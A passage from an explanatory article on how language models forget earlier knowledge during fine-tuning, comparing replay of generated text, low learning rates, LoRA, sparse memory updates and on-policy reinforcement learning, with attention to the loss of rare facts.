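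For a test closer to practical use, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. This model had been trained to answer users, so it was not obvious how to make it generate its old training text. They gave it only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text much like pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report, an article about Cinderella and a Python program.

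Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by average accuracy on three sets of science and general knowledge questions. Plain fine-tuning lowered this accuracy. The KL penalty prevented almost all of the drop, whether it was applied to the generated text or to public training data from another model, OLMo 3. Training on the OLMo text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest that the next-token loss forced the model to learn an unfamiliar collection of text, whereas the KL penalty only required it to keep its own predictions on that text.

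The method requires extra computation to generate the text and train on it. By default, each replay batch was a quarter the size of the batch of new data. None of the tests covered either rare facts or the behaviours that Llama learned after pretraining, such as refusing harmful requests. Text resembling pretraining data may rarely involve those behaviours.

### What generated text may leave out

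Even a perfect generator would usually miss very rare facts in a limited sample. If a fact appears once per billion tokens on average, half a billion tokens have a 61% chance of missing it, whether the text is generated or real. A model may also have learned the fact poorly and write it less often than it appeared in the training data. Generated text can then at best preserve what the model has learned, whereas the original documents could also strengthen it.

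The settings used to generate text can make this worse. Language models choose each token at random according to its probability, but developers often lower the "temperature", which makes likely tokens likelier. If two possible answers have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 squares both and rescales them to add up to 100%, which reduces the second to 1.2%. Some programs also discard all but the most likely tokens, so a rare answer may never appear. Marek and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, for the models they pretrained.

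Research on model collapse suggests that losses can build up over repeated rounds. Model collapse is the decline of models that train on generated text, generate more text, and pass it on to the next model. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe common patterns becoming more frequent while rare ones gradually disappear. In their summary of the process, the training data for round t are

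D_t = (1 − λ_t) · human data + λ_t · generated data

where λ_t is the share of generated data. When this share is large, each model learns from data that have already lost some of their rare parts. Xie and Hu name poor performance on rare entities as an early sign of collapse.

Chance alone can remove a pattern, because once a generated sample contains no copies, the next model has nothing to learn it from. Suppose the first sample contains three copies on average, and each new model produces the pattern exactly as often as it appeared in the sample it was trained on. The chance that the pattern is absent is then 5% in the first sample and 39% by the fifth.

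Replay should be less fragile than this, because it continues training a model whose weights already contain the pattern instead of training a new one. But Marek and colleagues repeatedly generated replay from the latest model in their four-task experiment, and a long series of updates would repeat that step many more times. Such replay may undersample rare facts, which the model would then lose, but this is an inference from how sampling works and from model collapse. To test it, researchers could plant facts in the training data at known frequencies, count how often they appear in the generated text, and measure recall after each update.

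### Limited capacity and low learning rates

Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no room for more information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. By those estimates, a model with 6 million weights can hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

They pretrained such models on mostly English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty on generated text. A model that had trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English. In a related experiment, every model could reach a set level of Spanish under a weak penalty, but forgetting was severe. Under a strong penalty, small models and those with very long pretraining failed to reach that level within 100 passes through the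 data.

Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, but replay made more difference than size. Springer and colleagues also found that long pretraining made models more fragile, possibly because their capacity is limited. However, most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3, trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight, falls between the two extremes, and the results don't show how close it is to its capacity limit.

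Gu and colleagues' capacity argument implies that a model with no spare capacity would probably lose rare patterns first, because retaining a fact that seldom appears in the replayed text does little to lower the average loss. This is also an inference, since Marek and colleagues measured only the average loss.

A low learning rate offers some protection even when training includes no old data. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small models to the same Spanish loss at different rates, lower rates led to less forgetting. Once the rate was low enough, lowering it further did not reduce forgetting any more, and halving it doubled the number of training steps needed.

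The gradient rule can explain both results. To a first approximation, the damage depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If halving the rate doubles the number of steps, this first-order damage stays the same. The damage due to curvature depends on the number of steps multiplied by the square of the rate, so it halves. A lower rate therefore reduces the damage from taking large steps, but not the damage from moving the weights to where they suit the new data and harm the old.

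A low learning rate can help protect a rare pattern even without a sample that contains it, but it can't remove a lasting conflict between the pattern and the new data. Replay let the models train at a high learning rate with little average forgetting, which saved time. But a rare pattern missing from the replayed text would get no direct correction for the damage caused by the larger steps.

### Training fewer weights

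Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small set of added weights, which might reduce forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Dan Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that it forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. In Marek and colleagues' test on mathematical text, however, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

The two studies tested low-rank adaptation under very different conditions. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on several passes through 10 million tokens, and measured forgetting by the loss on pretraining text. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights on code and mathematics, and measured forgetting with general benchmarks. The difference in learning rate may matter most. Marek and colleagues used 0.00001 for every method, while Biderman and colleagues chose a rate for each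 method. Low-rank adaptation usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the low shared rate may have put it at a disadvantage.

Marek and colleagues' result therefore shows that low-rank adaptation doesn't always cause less forgetting, but one setting isn't enough to show that it usually causes more. In Kalajdzievski's experiments, the adapted model forgot more as it learned more of the new data, which suggests a more general limit. Although the original weights stay the same, the added weights change the model's output on old inputs too.

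The method does keep rare patterns recoverable, because removing the added weights restores the original model exactly. Developers can keep separate sets of added weights for separate tasks and switch them on only when needed. Rare patterns lose this protection while a set is on, and the model needs a way to select which set to use. Chen and colleagues note that separating tasks this way can also weaken the transfer of knowledge between them.

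Sparse memory updates, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, are more selective about which weights to change. The model has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few for each input. Fine-tuning changes only the slots that the new data use heavily and the old data use little, so most stored information stays untouched. This method has the same weakness as elastic weight consolidation. A slot used for one rare fact also gets little use in the old data, so the method may overwrite it if the new data use it too. This weakness is inferred from the selection rule and would need to be tested.

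### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers supplied by someone else. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with a Qwen 2.5 model of 3 billion weights. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results for each method. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks with hardly any change in scores on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only with substantial forgetting.

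Their explanation is that many different answers can be right, and reinforcement learning favours those the model already tends to give. They studied this in a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the network answers 4 with a probability of 60%, 2 with 30% and 3 with 10%. Two ways of reaching 99% accuracy are:

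- Shift probability from the wrong answer to the two right ones, which gives 66% for 4, 33% for 2 and 1% for 3. The KL divergence from the original probabilities is 0.14 nats.
- Learn to answer 8, because the supplied label is 8, which gives 97% for 8 and 1% for each of the others. The divergence is 3.7 nats.

Both networks are equally accurate, but the second has changed far more. In the researchers' experiment, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a separate set of clothing images. In the language models, it explained 71%. The researchers also constructed the set of correct labels that required the smallest divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from the answers the model trains on rather than the algorithm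 itself. The researchers say they don't fully understand why a change on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere.

Shenfeld and colleagues cite a different explanation from Lai and colleagues, who attribute the advantage to learning from wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning does not do. But when Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods, an on-policy method that did not penalise wrong answers also changed the model only slightly and preserved its old abilities.

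*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested another explanation, the explicit KL penalty that reinforcement learning often includes to keep the model close to its starting point. Removing this penalty made little difference in experiments with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights, except when the Llama models trained on following instructions. The researchers conclude that training on the model's own current answers is the main protection. This agrees with *RL's Razor*, where the models also trained without an explicit penalty.

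In a simulation, whether reinforcement learning preserved old knowledge better than supervised training depended on the starting model. The simulation represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate peaks in a distribution. When the model could form only one peak, the equivalent of reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old peak, with overlap falling by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the supervised equivalent. When the model had a second peak to move, reinforcement learning left the old one largely intact, while supervised training lowered the overlap by 0.12. Real language models presumably resemble the second case, but the simulation doesn't prove that.

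Generating and scoring answers throughout training takes a lot of compute. Chen, Razin and colleagues used less by doing supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model generated at the start of each pass through the data. This substantially reduced forgetting, but using only answers from the original model was not enough.

A smaller overall change should leave more rare facts intact, but neither study tested this. Within the new task, on-policy training may make rare answers rarer. If a model gives an unusual correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, 64 attempts have only a 0.6% chance of including it, and rewarding the common answers takes probability away from it. The method is also poorly suited to teaching a new arbitrary fact. A model that has never encountered a customer's code has a one in 1,024 chance of guessing it on each attempt, and it gets no reward until it guesses correctly.
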